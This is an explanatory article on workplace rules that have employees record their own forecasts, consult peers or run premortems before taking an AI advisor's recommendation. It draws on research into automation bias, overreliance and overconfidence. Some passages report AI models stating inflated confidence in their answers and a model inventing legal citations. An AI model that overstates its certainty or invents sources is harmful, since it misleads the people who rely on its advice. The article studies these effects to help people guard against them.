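# Company rules that require independent judgment, peer discussion or worst-case review before staff consult an AI advisor

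## What the rules require and what they are meant to prevent

Some firms and researchers propose that employees do some of their own thinking about a decision before they consult an AI advisor, which is an AI model that gives a recommendation, forecast or analysis to the person who makes the final decision. The proposals have three main steps. Pre-commitment means recording one's own judgment, reasons and confidence before seeing the AI's answer. In peer discussion, colleagues exchange judgments and reasons before anyone consults the AI. A worst-case review is a structured search for ways a plan or forecast could fail.

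The steps are meant to prevent overconfidence, which is confidence higher than accuracy warrants, and overreliance, which is accepting wrong AI advice. Researchers studied both long before chatbots existed. Most of the direct evidence on the safeguards comes from medicine and online experiments, and very little comes from companies, so a firm that adopts such a rule is relying mostly on evidence from other settings.

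### A sales forecast with and without a rule

Suppose a manager at a kitchenware company has to forecast first-year sales of a new coffee grinder. She must place the factory order by Friday, and any grinders that don't sell will sit in a warehouse. (The numbers in this example are fictional.)

With no rule in place, she pastes the product description and three years of sales data into an AI model before she has a figure of her own. It returns an estimate of 60,000 units with a page of reasons. The reasons look sound, so she places the order, trimming it to 58,000 to be prudent. That may be a good forecast, but nobody, including the manager, can now say what she would have forecast alone, so the company can't tell whether the AI improved her judgment or replaced it.

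Under a pre-commitment rule, she first writes down her own forecast of 40,000 units, with a 90% range of 25,000 to 60,000, and her reasons: the company's last grinder sold 38,000, and a large retailer has just cut its shelf space. Then she asks the AI model and gets the same 60,000. She now has a 20,000-unit gap to explain, which she did not have when 60,000 was the only number she had seen. Maybe the model had no information about the retailer, in which case its figure is probably too high, or maybe the figure reflects a rise in demand that she had missed.

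Peer discussion also comes before the AI's answer, but it adds other people's information. The sales lead may know that the retailer plans to restore the shelf space in spring, and the supply manager may have heard that a competitor has a similar grinder on the way. If the manager circulated the AI's figure of 60,000 first, her colleagues might start from that number and leave out things they would otherwise have mentioned.

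For a worst-case review, also done before she consults the AI, she looks for ways the plan could fail. A common form is the premortem, in which people assume that the plan has already failed and explain why. She might imagine that 30,000 grinders are in the warehouse a year from now and ask what happened. The answers may leave her central forecast unchanged but lower the bottom of her range, or lead her to change the order, say to a first batch of 30,000 with an option on more.

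### Overconfidence and calibration

Researchers had used the word "overconfidence" for three different mistakes, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates. Overestimation is thinking that one performed better than one did, as when a manager believes that eight of her last ten forecasts came close but only five did. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when she thinks she is the best forecaster in the department but half of her colleagues do better. Overprecision is being too sure of an answer, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow.

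Of these, overprecision is the most relevant to a sales forecast. Researchers test for it by asking a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and having people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. According to Moore and Healy, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If the manager gives a 90% range for each of 20 products and is well calibrated, actual sales should fall inside about 18 of the ranges. If she is like the people in those experiments, they will fall inside fewer than 10. If she gives each of 50 launches an 80% chance of breaking even and 30 of them do, the rate is 60% and she was overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 45 do, she was underconfident. A company needs a record of many forecasts to judge calibration, because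 even a good forecaster's 90% range should miss one time in ten.

The three mistakes do not always occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own performance yet believe they did better than others. Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's, so their estimates of themselves move toward what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others move further toward it. Because forecasting sales of a new product is hard, a manager might overestimate her own accuracy and still rank herself below her colleagues. She might perhaps also rank herself below an AI model, but that is an extrapolation Moore and Healy did not test. Overprecision seems to be the most persistent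 of the three mistakes, which is a good reason for a pre-commitment form to include a range as well as a single number. However, much of the evidence comes from quiz questions, which can be checked immediately, while a sales forecast cannot be checked for a year.

### Overreliance, underreliance and decision quality

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. An employee may distrust an AI model and follow it anyway to save time. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting AI advice that is right. It can come from overrating one's own ability or from having seen the system fail before, and researchers call the tendency to avoid such advice algorithm aversion. The manager overrelied if she ordered 58,000 grinders and only 42,000 sell,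 and underrelied if she held to her own 40,000 and 61,000 sell.

To tell good reliance from bad, an observer needs to know what the person thought before the advice. Psychology experiments on advice-taking supplied a set-up for this, the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" decides, receives advice and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind. The informative cases are the ones in which the person and the AI disagree at the start. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch the grinder at all, there are four:

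| Manager's first judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |

When the manager and the AI advisor both start out right, a correct final decision does not show whether the manager can tell good advice from bad. For that reason, Raees and Papangelis warn against measuring success by how often people agree with an AI or how much they say they trust it. Of the 22 studies in their review, 20 recruited novices, so the findings may not apply to firms.

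A sales forecast is a number, so researchers can measure how far the person moved. The usual quantity is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast)

If the manager moves from 40,000 to 50,000 after seeing 60,000, the weight is 10,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. Whether a weight is good depends on actual sales, so moving halfway is an excellent choice if the grinder sells 50,000 and a poor one if it sells 38,000.

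A safeguard must therefore be judged by decision quality, meaning how good the final decision is by a stated measure such as accuracy, forecast error or calibration. For example, an AI advisor might be right on 80 of 100 launch-or-cancel decisions. Without a rule, the manager accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 5 of the 80 right ones, so she makes 83 correct decisions (75 plus 8). With a rule that makes her more suspicious, she accepts only 4 wrong answers but rejects 20 right ones, so she makes 76 correct decisions (60 plus 16). The rule reduces overreliance by two thirds but makes her decisions less accurate.

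Lower confidence is no better as a goal. A manager who forecast sales of zero to a million units for every product would almost never be wrong, but her forecasts would not help anyone plan production. Strategy is harder to score than sales because some questions have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe of life choices and creative decisions. For strategy, the firm can judge the rule only if it says in advance what will count as a good result.

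### Where the forcing steps come from

Much of the case for making people think before they accept a machine's answer comes from research on automation bias. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for errors that arise when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A manager who adopts a bad AI forecast makes an error of commission. If she never considers the competitor's grinder because the AI's answer did not mention it, she makes an error of omission.

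Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both errors with 80 students on simple flight-simulator tasks. Half of them had a computerised monitoring aid and were warned that it could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to flag six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong prompt, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these prompts. The aided students still did better overall in this report, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 events against 83.68, so an aid can be worth having even if it introduces new mistakes.

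Experienced professionals made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew this but did not act on it, which is a strong argument for building a step into the procedure instead of relying on good intentions.

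It is much less clear which step a rule should require. Skitka ran a second experiment with students working alone or in pairs. Adding a crew member did not reduce commission errors, and neither did a "Verify" prompt on the screen or an instruction that participants must check every directive. Only explicit training about the two kinds of error helped. Participants who received it averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 under the normal training, but it did not reduce omissions. A company rule that only tells staff to check the AI's output looks similar to the measures that failed. Peer discussion differs from adding a crew member, though, because Skitka's co-pilots watched the same display while doing multiplication problems, and the procedure did not have them form and exchange judgments before the aid gave its prompt.

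In medicine, forcing steps began with diagnosis. Croskerry's *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) proposed that emergency doctors learn to monitor their own thinking and prevent predictable errors. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* explains that bias takes effect when the doctor believes the diagnosis is settled, so awareness alone is a weak remedy. (Skitka's training result suggests otherwise, but it comes from one experiment with students.) The diagnostic time-out therefore adds a pause at a fixed point or after a particular event. For example, when a patient does not improve on asthma treatment, the doctor stops to ask whether the illness is asthma at all before adding another drug. For this pause, *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* recommends a technique very close to a premortem,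 in which the doctor imagines a future where the current diagnosis has turned out wrong.

In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) similarly adapted checklists for diagnosis from those used by airline pilots and nuclear plant operators. Results have been mixed. AHRQ, the US federal agency for health-care quality, describes a test in which neither of two types of checklist significantly improved the reading of electrocardiograms, although several earlier studies had found a benefit from one of them.

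Automation bias also appeared in hospitals once computers began to offer diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment where 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and even among very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Better software may not solve the problem, since *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites evidence that people check highly accurate systems less and so catch fewer of the remaining errors.

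Designers of AI tools now use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a built-in step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Pre-commitment counts as one if the software withholds the AI's forecast until the manager has entered her own. More steps do not always give more protection. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans for writing tasks, and a question about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most. Adding a what-if question after it did not reduce overreliance further, though participants rated the what-if question as more helpful.

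### Which decisions the rules cover

The rules are for forecasts, investments, strategy and professional opinions, such as a lawyer's view of a client's chances in court. In these cases, someone has to commit to a judgment before the outcome is known, mistakes have serious consequences, and the employee often has information that the AI lacks. Little research examines such decisions directly. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that screen job applicants, reports no known earlier work on automation bias in that task.

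The rules don't cover routine drafting and lookup. An employee who wants a politer email or a customs code has no prior judgment worth recording, and a premortem on the email would take more time than it is worth. Such work can still go wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. Pre-commitment would have done little to prevent this, but the lawyers could have caught the error by looking up the cases.

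These rules are harder to apply when a factual lookup turns into a judgment. If a manager asks an AI model for the size of the coffee-grinder market and multiplies the answer by her company's usual share, she has obtained a sales forecast without asking for one. A rule that covers only requests containing the word "forecast" would miss this, so it is better to base the rule on how she intends to use the number.

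## How AI advice raises confidence, even when it is wrong

People judge how much they know partly by how easily an answer comes to them. If the manager forecasts the coffee grinder's sales on her own, she has to guess what the retailer will do, changes her figure twice and ends up with a wide range. She can tell from the effort that the forecast is shaky. If she asks an AI model, it returns a forecast of 60,000 units and a page of reasons in seconds. The page is easy to read, so she doesn't get the same sign that the forecast may be shaky.

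Her confidence can also rise because she mistakes information from the model for her own knowledge. After reading its account of the coffee-grinder market, she may believe that she understands the market. She may also adopt the model's overconfidence. If it gives a range of 55,000 to 65,000 when 30,000 to 90,000 would be realistic, her plan will probably contain the narrow range.

Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly on lay participants doing puzzles or quizzes. On fluency, Koch's (2026) review of this research, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

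### Puzzles with planted errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance and 1,372 participants in total. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

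Participants answered seven such problems. Those with AI access could ask GPT-4o anything in a chat inside the survey before typing in their own answer. For each problem, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale in both cases.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 people without AI got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to an AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time.

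Access to the assistant also raised average confidence by about 12 percentage points, from 65.3% to 77.0%. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so accuracy with AI averaged roughly 51%, about 5 points higher than without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among participants who had faced more of the faulty problems.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The name goes somewhat beyond the data, because they measured people's answers and not how people reached them. Someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied it without reading. Participants also had no reason to expect the assistant to be wrong half the time, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-performing system can be sensible.

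In the second experiment (485 people), some participants had 30 seconds per problem. In the third (450 people), some earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Everyone had AI access except on one randomly placed problem. The table shows how often people were right. Its last two columns cover only those who consulted the assistant at least twice.

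| Condition | Problem without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure made people less accurate whether the advice was right or wrong. Still, people in a hurry with good advice did much better than people with unlimited time and no advice, so a rule that kept staff from using the AI before a deadline could make their work less accurate.

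Reward and feedback helped people tell good advice from bad. People who consulted the assistant rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Even so, the regular users in the table were still 44 points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In this experiment, participants' confidence, which they rated after every problem, averaged 82.2% with AI available and 77.5% without. It did not differ significantly between when the assistant was right and when it was wrong.

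A company can copy only part of this treatment. It can give a manager a bonus for accurate forecasts, but it can't tell her within seconds that her sales forecast was wrong. Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether participants would have preferred not to answer. That option is valuable in business, because a manager who admits she doesn't know might pay for a survey or place a smaller first order. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI advice affects this choice. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline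 any of them. Such details seldom appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered nearly all the questions incorrectly.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it increasingly does in search engines and office software. People who saw it and had no reward for accuracy declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

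One of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, but the share of right answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Since fewer answers were right with AI, some people must have accepted the model's wrong answers in place of right ones they already had or could have reached.

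Other participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more likely right than wrong. With AI, they still declined just 2% of the questions and got 17% right. That works out to a loss of roughly 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question in the next experiment, people with AI declined 8% of the questions, still far below the 41% declined by people without it. Paying participants also led them to ask for advice less often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less willing to use their own judgment, but not less able to. The sums were tiny, though, and larger ones might have had more effect.

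These results fit the idea that a fluent answer removes the signs that a question is hard, but people may also have simply trusted the AI, or found it easier to commit once they had an answer available.

### Taking credit for the model's work

Earlier research on internet search suggests that people may mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite evidence that people who have searched online overrate how well they can explain things. The usual explanation is that they confuse information they can easily look up with what they know.

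The evidence that advice from generative AI raises confidence is weaker than one might expect. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a recruitment event. They randomly chose about half the participants to receive an AI-written plan for two of the events. Everyone rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each event. Receiving a plan raised confidence in the AI but made no difference to self-confidence on average.

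The advice had no average effect on self-confidence, but the paper still reports a boost because it found an interaction in which ratings before and after the task matched less closely among people who received advice. Together, these results imply that people who started out unsure ended slightly more confident than similar people without advice, while those who started out confident ended slightly less so. The advice also had no effect on how confident people were about planning a later event alone.

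Another result from this experiment, on errors of omission, may matter more to firms. The researchers had removed three important steps from each AI plan. Participants without advice included 24.7% of these steps in their own plans, while participants with advice included only 17.9%. The advised plans were still more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer against 43.5% for the unadvised plans. A manager could therefore reasonably feel that the AI had improved her plan, even if the plan lacked a step it needed to succeed.

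Koch also describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues on reasoning problems like those in law-school admission tests. In the first, people using an AI model scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but with AI this pattern flattened or disappeared. People also overestimate themselves on such tests without AI, so the AI may not have caused the error, but scoring higher did not eliminate it.

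### Overconfidence that starts with the model

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how overconfident the models are. They used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and asked each model for an answer and the probability that it was right. All five models overestimated that probability, from 20% for o1 to 60% for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in between. People who answered a sample of the questions were right 66% of the time and expected to be right 70% of the time, so they were much better calibrated than models of similar accuracy.

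In a second experiment, participants answered a question, stated their confidence, saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise both their answer and their confidence. Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, depending on the condition, but it raised confidence more. Overconfidence started at about 4 points. It grew by 4.2 points among participants who saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 among those who also saw how confident the model was, with no significant further gain in accuracy. The two conditions differed only in whether people saw the model's confidence, so this is good evidence that confidence passes from a model to its user.

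Nearly all of the change came from people who were unsure at the start. When they saw both the answer and the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. People who were confident in their answers changed little. A manager forecasting a new product is probably closer to the unsure group.

Participants in this experiment recorded an answer and a confidence level before they saw the model's, but their overconfidence still grew. Pre-commitment alone may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

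Sun and colleagues also use an economic model to show why better accuracy may not make up for overconfidence. If someone invests more when success looks more likely, overconfidence leads them to invest too much. Suppose the AI improves the manager's sales forecast a little but persuades her that it is nearly certain. She might then order 58,000 grinders at once. With a less accurate but more cautious forecast, she would have ordered 30,000 with an option to buy more. If sales disappoint, the company loses more money with the larger order, even though the forecast behind it was more accurate.

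The effect may outlast the conversation. According to Koch, an experiment by Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and that those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained confident after they stopped using it. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Stock forecasts that follow the trend

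For business forecasts, the closest evidence on the models themselves comes from finance. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) mainly tested GPT-4o. They gave it twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that human forecasters had entered earlier. Both GPT-4o and the human forecasters gave recent returns the most weight. But stocks that have risen over periods this short tend to fall back, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the following week's returns. When the researchers asked for forecasts of the S&P 500 index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in a similar way.

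Chen and colleagues then picked 500 stock-months at random from 1926 to 2023. For each, they gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns and asked for an expected return and an 80% range. Its average forecast was 2.0% a month, compared with an average of 1.38% in the data it received and an actual average return of 1.12%. Its ranges contained the actual return about 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet, contained it 78% of the time. Returns came in above the model's range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time, so the model underestimated how often stocks have very high returns, even though its average forecast was too high.

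Better prompts only partly reduced the extrapolation. Chen and colleagues tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and telling the model to avoid behavioural biases. Their most effective method was to have GPT-4o reflect on the main findings of a study of investors' expectations and write a new prompt based on them. This cut the extrapolation by roughly 30%. A company that tells its staff to ask for "an unbiased forecast" should expect a smaller reduction.

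Sales are usually steadier than stock returns, so following the trend is often sensible for an established product. But the results were very similar when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, which suggests that the tendency is not confined to stocks. GPT-4o's ranges were also less badly calibrated than those of the chief financial officers in an earlier survey, so an executive with very narrow ranges might improve by copying the model's. Chen and colleagues did not study users, so the claim that a model's narrow range makes a manager overconfident is an inference from the quiz experiments.

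### If the model is usually right

In most of these experiments, the AI advice was wrong far more often than the advice a manager would normally get. Shaw and Nave planted errors in half the answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions their model would fail. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. The models Sun and Chen tested are also well behind current ones.

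A more accurate assistant could reduce overconfidence. If the assistant in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been right on 95% of the problems and participants had otherwise behaved the same, they would have got about 69% right. Their confidence of 77% would then have been 8 points too high, compared with about 20 points for people without AI. By this rough calculation, access to AI reduces overconfidence on average once the assistant is right about two thirds of the time.

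Even a model that is good on average will get a few of a company's decisions wrong. On those, people may be as misled and confident as in the experiments, or more so if they have stopped checking. They are likely to include decisions that depend on information the company has and the model lacks, such as the retailer's plans for its shelves.

Most participants were also online recruits or visitors to a university laboratory with no special knowledge of the puzzles or films, whereas a manager at a firm may have sold kitchen equipment for 15 years. Koch cites a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who use AI in knowledge work. Those with more confidence in their own abilities reported scrutinising the AI's output more, and those with more trust in the AI reported less critical thinking. Expertise may therefore offer some protection, but the survey relied on people's descriptions of their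 own habits and measured their confidence rather than their expertise.

### Refusing good advice to look competent

People can also take too little AI advice. In a study of 249 people that Koch summarises, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject recommendations they should have accepted. Another cause is worry about how relying on AI looks to others.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, the worker chose a category, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They also knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had changed their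 answer after the AI's recommendation.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their switching was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group. Workers in the visible group were no better at choosing when to switch, and they spent slightly longer on their first answers without improving them. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI recommendation.

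Almog's model of the worker's choice shows where the loss comes from. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below the AI's accuracy, here 85%. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, she lowers that threshold. With a threshold of 75%, she keeps her own answer whenever she is between 75% and 85% sure of it, even though the AI is more likely to be right. (The rule also assumes that her confidence is well calibrated, so an overconfident worker will reject good advice even if nobody is watching.)

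The workers mostly feared looking unsure of themselves. When Almog let them choose a trait for the firm to praise in public feedback, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also disclose their AI use. Their fear had some basis, because rehired workers who rated others penalised them slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three extra times than for giving one wrong answer, even though the raters earned more if they picked accurate colleagues. Reassuring the specialist about the workers' track records, and telling the workers that the specialist had been reassured, did not solve the problem.

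Almog's result is a problem for pre-commitment. A form that stores the manager's first forecast of 40,000 next to her final one shows her boss how far she moved towards the AI's figure. If she expects him to see that as weakness, she may stick with 40,000 when she has good reason to change it. However, the result comes from image sorting, which is very different from strategy, and in a company that praises heavy use of AI, managers could instead feel pressure to accept bad advice.

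## Recording one's own judgment before seeing the AI's answer

A firm has to decide what employees write down and when they see the AI's answer. Given how Almog's freelancers behaved when others could see them switch, it also has to decide who can see how far employees moved from their first judgment.

### What goes into the record

The manager first states exactly what she is forecasting, here the number of coffee grinders sold in the twelve months after launch. She then enters her estimate, a range with a stated confidence, her reasons, and the evidence that would change her mind. The last entry, which people will be tempted to skip, gives her a test for the AI's answer that she chose before seeing it. If she wrote that extra shelf space would raise her forecast, and the AI's reasons don't include shelf space, she has less reason to change her estimate.

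She then locks the entry, and only after that does the AI's answer appear. The AI can run earlier as long as she can't see its output. It should get the sales data and the product description but not her forecast, because a model that has seen her number may move towards it. Once she has read the answer, she makes a second entry and leaves the first one as it was. (These numbers are also fictional.)

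| | Before the AI's answer | After the AI's answer of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 40,000 | 48,000 |
| 90% range | 25,000 to 60,000 | 28,000 to 68,000 |
| Reasons | Last grinder sold 38,000; retailer cut shelf space | Home coffee sales are rising faster than she thought, but the AI assumed last year's shelf space |
| What would change it | Retailer restores the space; strong advance orders | Retailer confirms the space for spring |

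She has moved 8,000 of the 20,000 units between her figure and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.4. Her second range matters as much as her second forecast, because in Sun and colleagues' experiment recording a first answer did not stop overconfidence from growing. If her new range were 55,000 to 62,000 and she had learned nothing more about the retailer, her boss should ask why she had become so much more confident.

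Most experiments on the order of human and AI judgment had people enter little more than an answer. The extra entries are sensible, but they go beyond what researchers have tested.

### Independent errors and anchoring

A separate first forecast is useful because the manager and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose her forecasts typically miss by 15,000 units and the AI's by 10,000. Suppose also that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination then gives the AI's figure a weight of

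15² ÷ (15² + 10²) = 225 ÷ 325 ≈ 0.69

and she should move from 40,000 to about 54,000. Forecasts combined in this way would typically miss by about 8,300 units, which is better than either she or the AI could do alone. If she instead starts from the AI's 60,000 and trims it a little, her figure repeats most of the AI's error and the company gets hardly any of this benefit.

Recording her forecast can also lead her to revise it too little. People tend to stay too close to the first number they consider, which is called anchoring, and that number may be their own. If she moves only to 46,000, a weight of 0.3, she gives her own forecast more than twice the weight it deserves in this example. Writing down her reasons could make the problem worse, since she then has an argument to defend as well as a number, though this is a conjecture.

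A first judgment also affects how good the advice seems. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgment. This is reasonable up to a point, because two independent judgments that agree are better evidence than one. But a manager who checks the AI's reasoning only when it disagrees with her will miss the cases where they agree but are both wrong.

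If she sees the AI's answer first, she may anchor on 60,000 instead. The anchor further from actual sales does more harm, and nobody knows which one that is when she places the order.

### Tests with an AI that gave wrong answers

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) strongly influenced interest in having people commit to an answer first as a safeguard against overreliance on AI. It tested cognitive forcing functions in AI-assisted decisions. Participants looked at a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar taste. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it did better than those who saw it first. They followed the suggestion less often, but still did so some of the time.

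Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the order more directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public from Spain each read three criminal cases, with seven witness statements per case, and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave an assessment that agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

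People in the AI-first group saw the AI's assessment and clicked a button to confirm or modify it, then gave their own judgment with the assessment hidden. The human-first group did these two steps in reverse order. The table shows how many people were right in the case where the AI was wrong.

| Step | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI's assessment out of sight | 66.2% | 36.8% |
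| Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had not yet seen the AI's mistake judged much better than those who had. After seeing it, the group that had recorded its own judgments first lost most of its lead, and the remaining 9-point difference was not statistically significant. Recording a judgment first preserved a good initial answer but did little to protect the final decision.

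Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer, 10 of them in the human-first group. By subtraction, 32 of the 74 people in that group ended on "medium", which counted as wrong because the statements pointed clearly one way. The bad advice mostly made people hedge. In a firm, the equivalent might be a manager who has good grounds for cancelling a product but orders half the planned quantity after the AI recommends a launch.

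The buttons may explain part of this result, because both groups made their AI-assisted decision by confirming or changing the AI's assessment. A company could instead have the manager start from her own forecast and revise it, but Agudo and colleagues did not test that version.

In their second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers each judged nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. The researchers removed the more ambiguous statements, so an attentive person should have had no trouble judging the cases. This time people gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 for those who saw the AI's assessment first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Yet the two groups' final decisions were again almost the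 same. In the AI-assisted step, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw its assessment first.

In the first experiment, people who had seen a correct assessment made much better judgments than people who had not. In the second, larger experiment, that advantage was no longer significant. Agudo and colleagues still favour having the person judge first, with the AI as a second opinion. They would add a third party to settle disagreements, similar to the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person decides when a person and an AI disagree.

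They also describe an earlier study by Green and Chen with a more encouraging result. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial, some with help from an algorithm that was sometimes wrong. Those who made estimates both before and after seeing the algorithm's figure were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or never saw it.

The AI's influence may be stronger at work than in these experiments. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, the system the Catalan prison service uses to predict which inmates will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though fewer than one in five of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests that people who use a tool every day seldom overrule it, whereas five sixths of the participants in the first experiment did not adopt the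 wrong assessment. It doesn't prove overreliance, since the officials may be agreeing with correct assessments of low-risk inmates.

### Practice without AI is a weaker safeguard

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people would be better protected against an AI's errors if they had first done the task alone. In their third experiment, 197 online participants looked at simulated tissue samples and decided whether each showed an invented disease, based on whether most of its cells were dark or light. They classified 40 samples alone and 40 with recommendations from a fictitious AI, with some participants working alone first and others starting with the AI. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up 10 of the 40.

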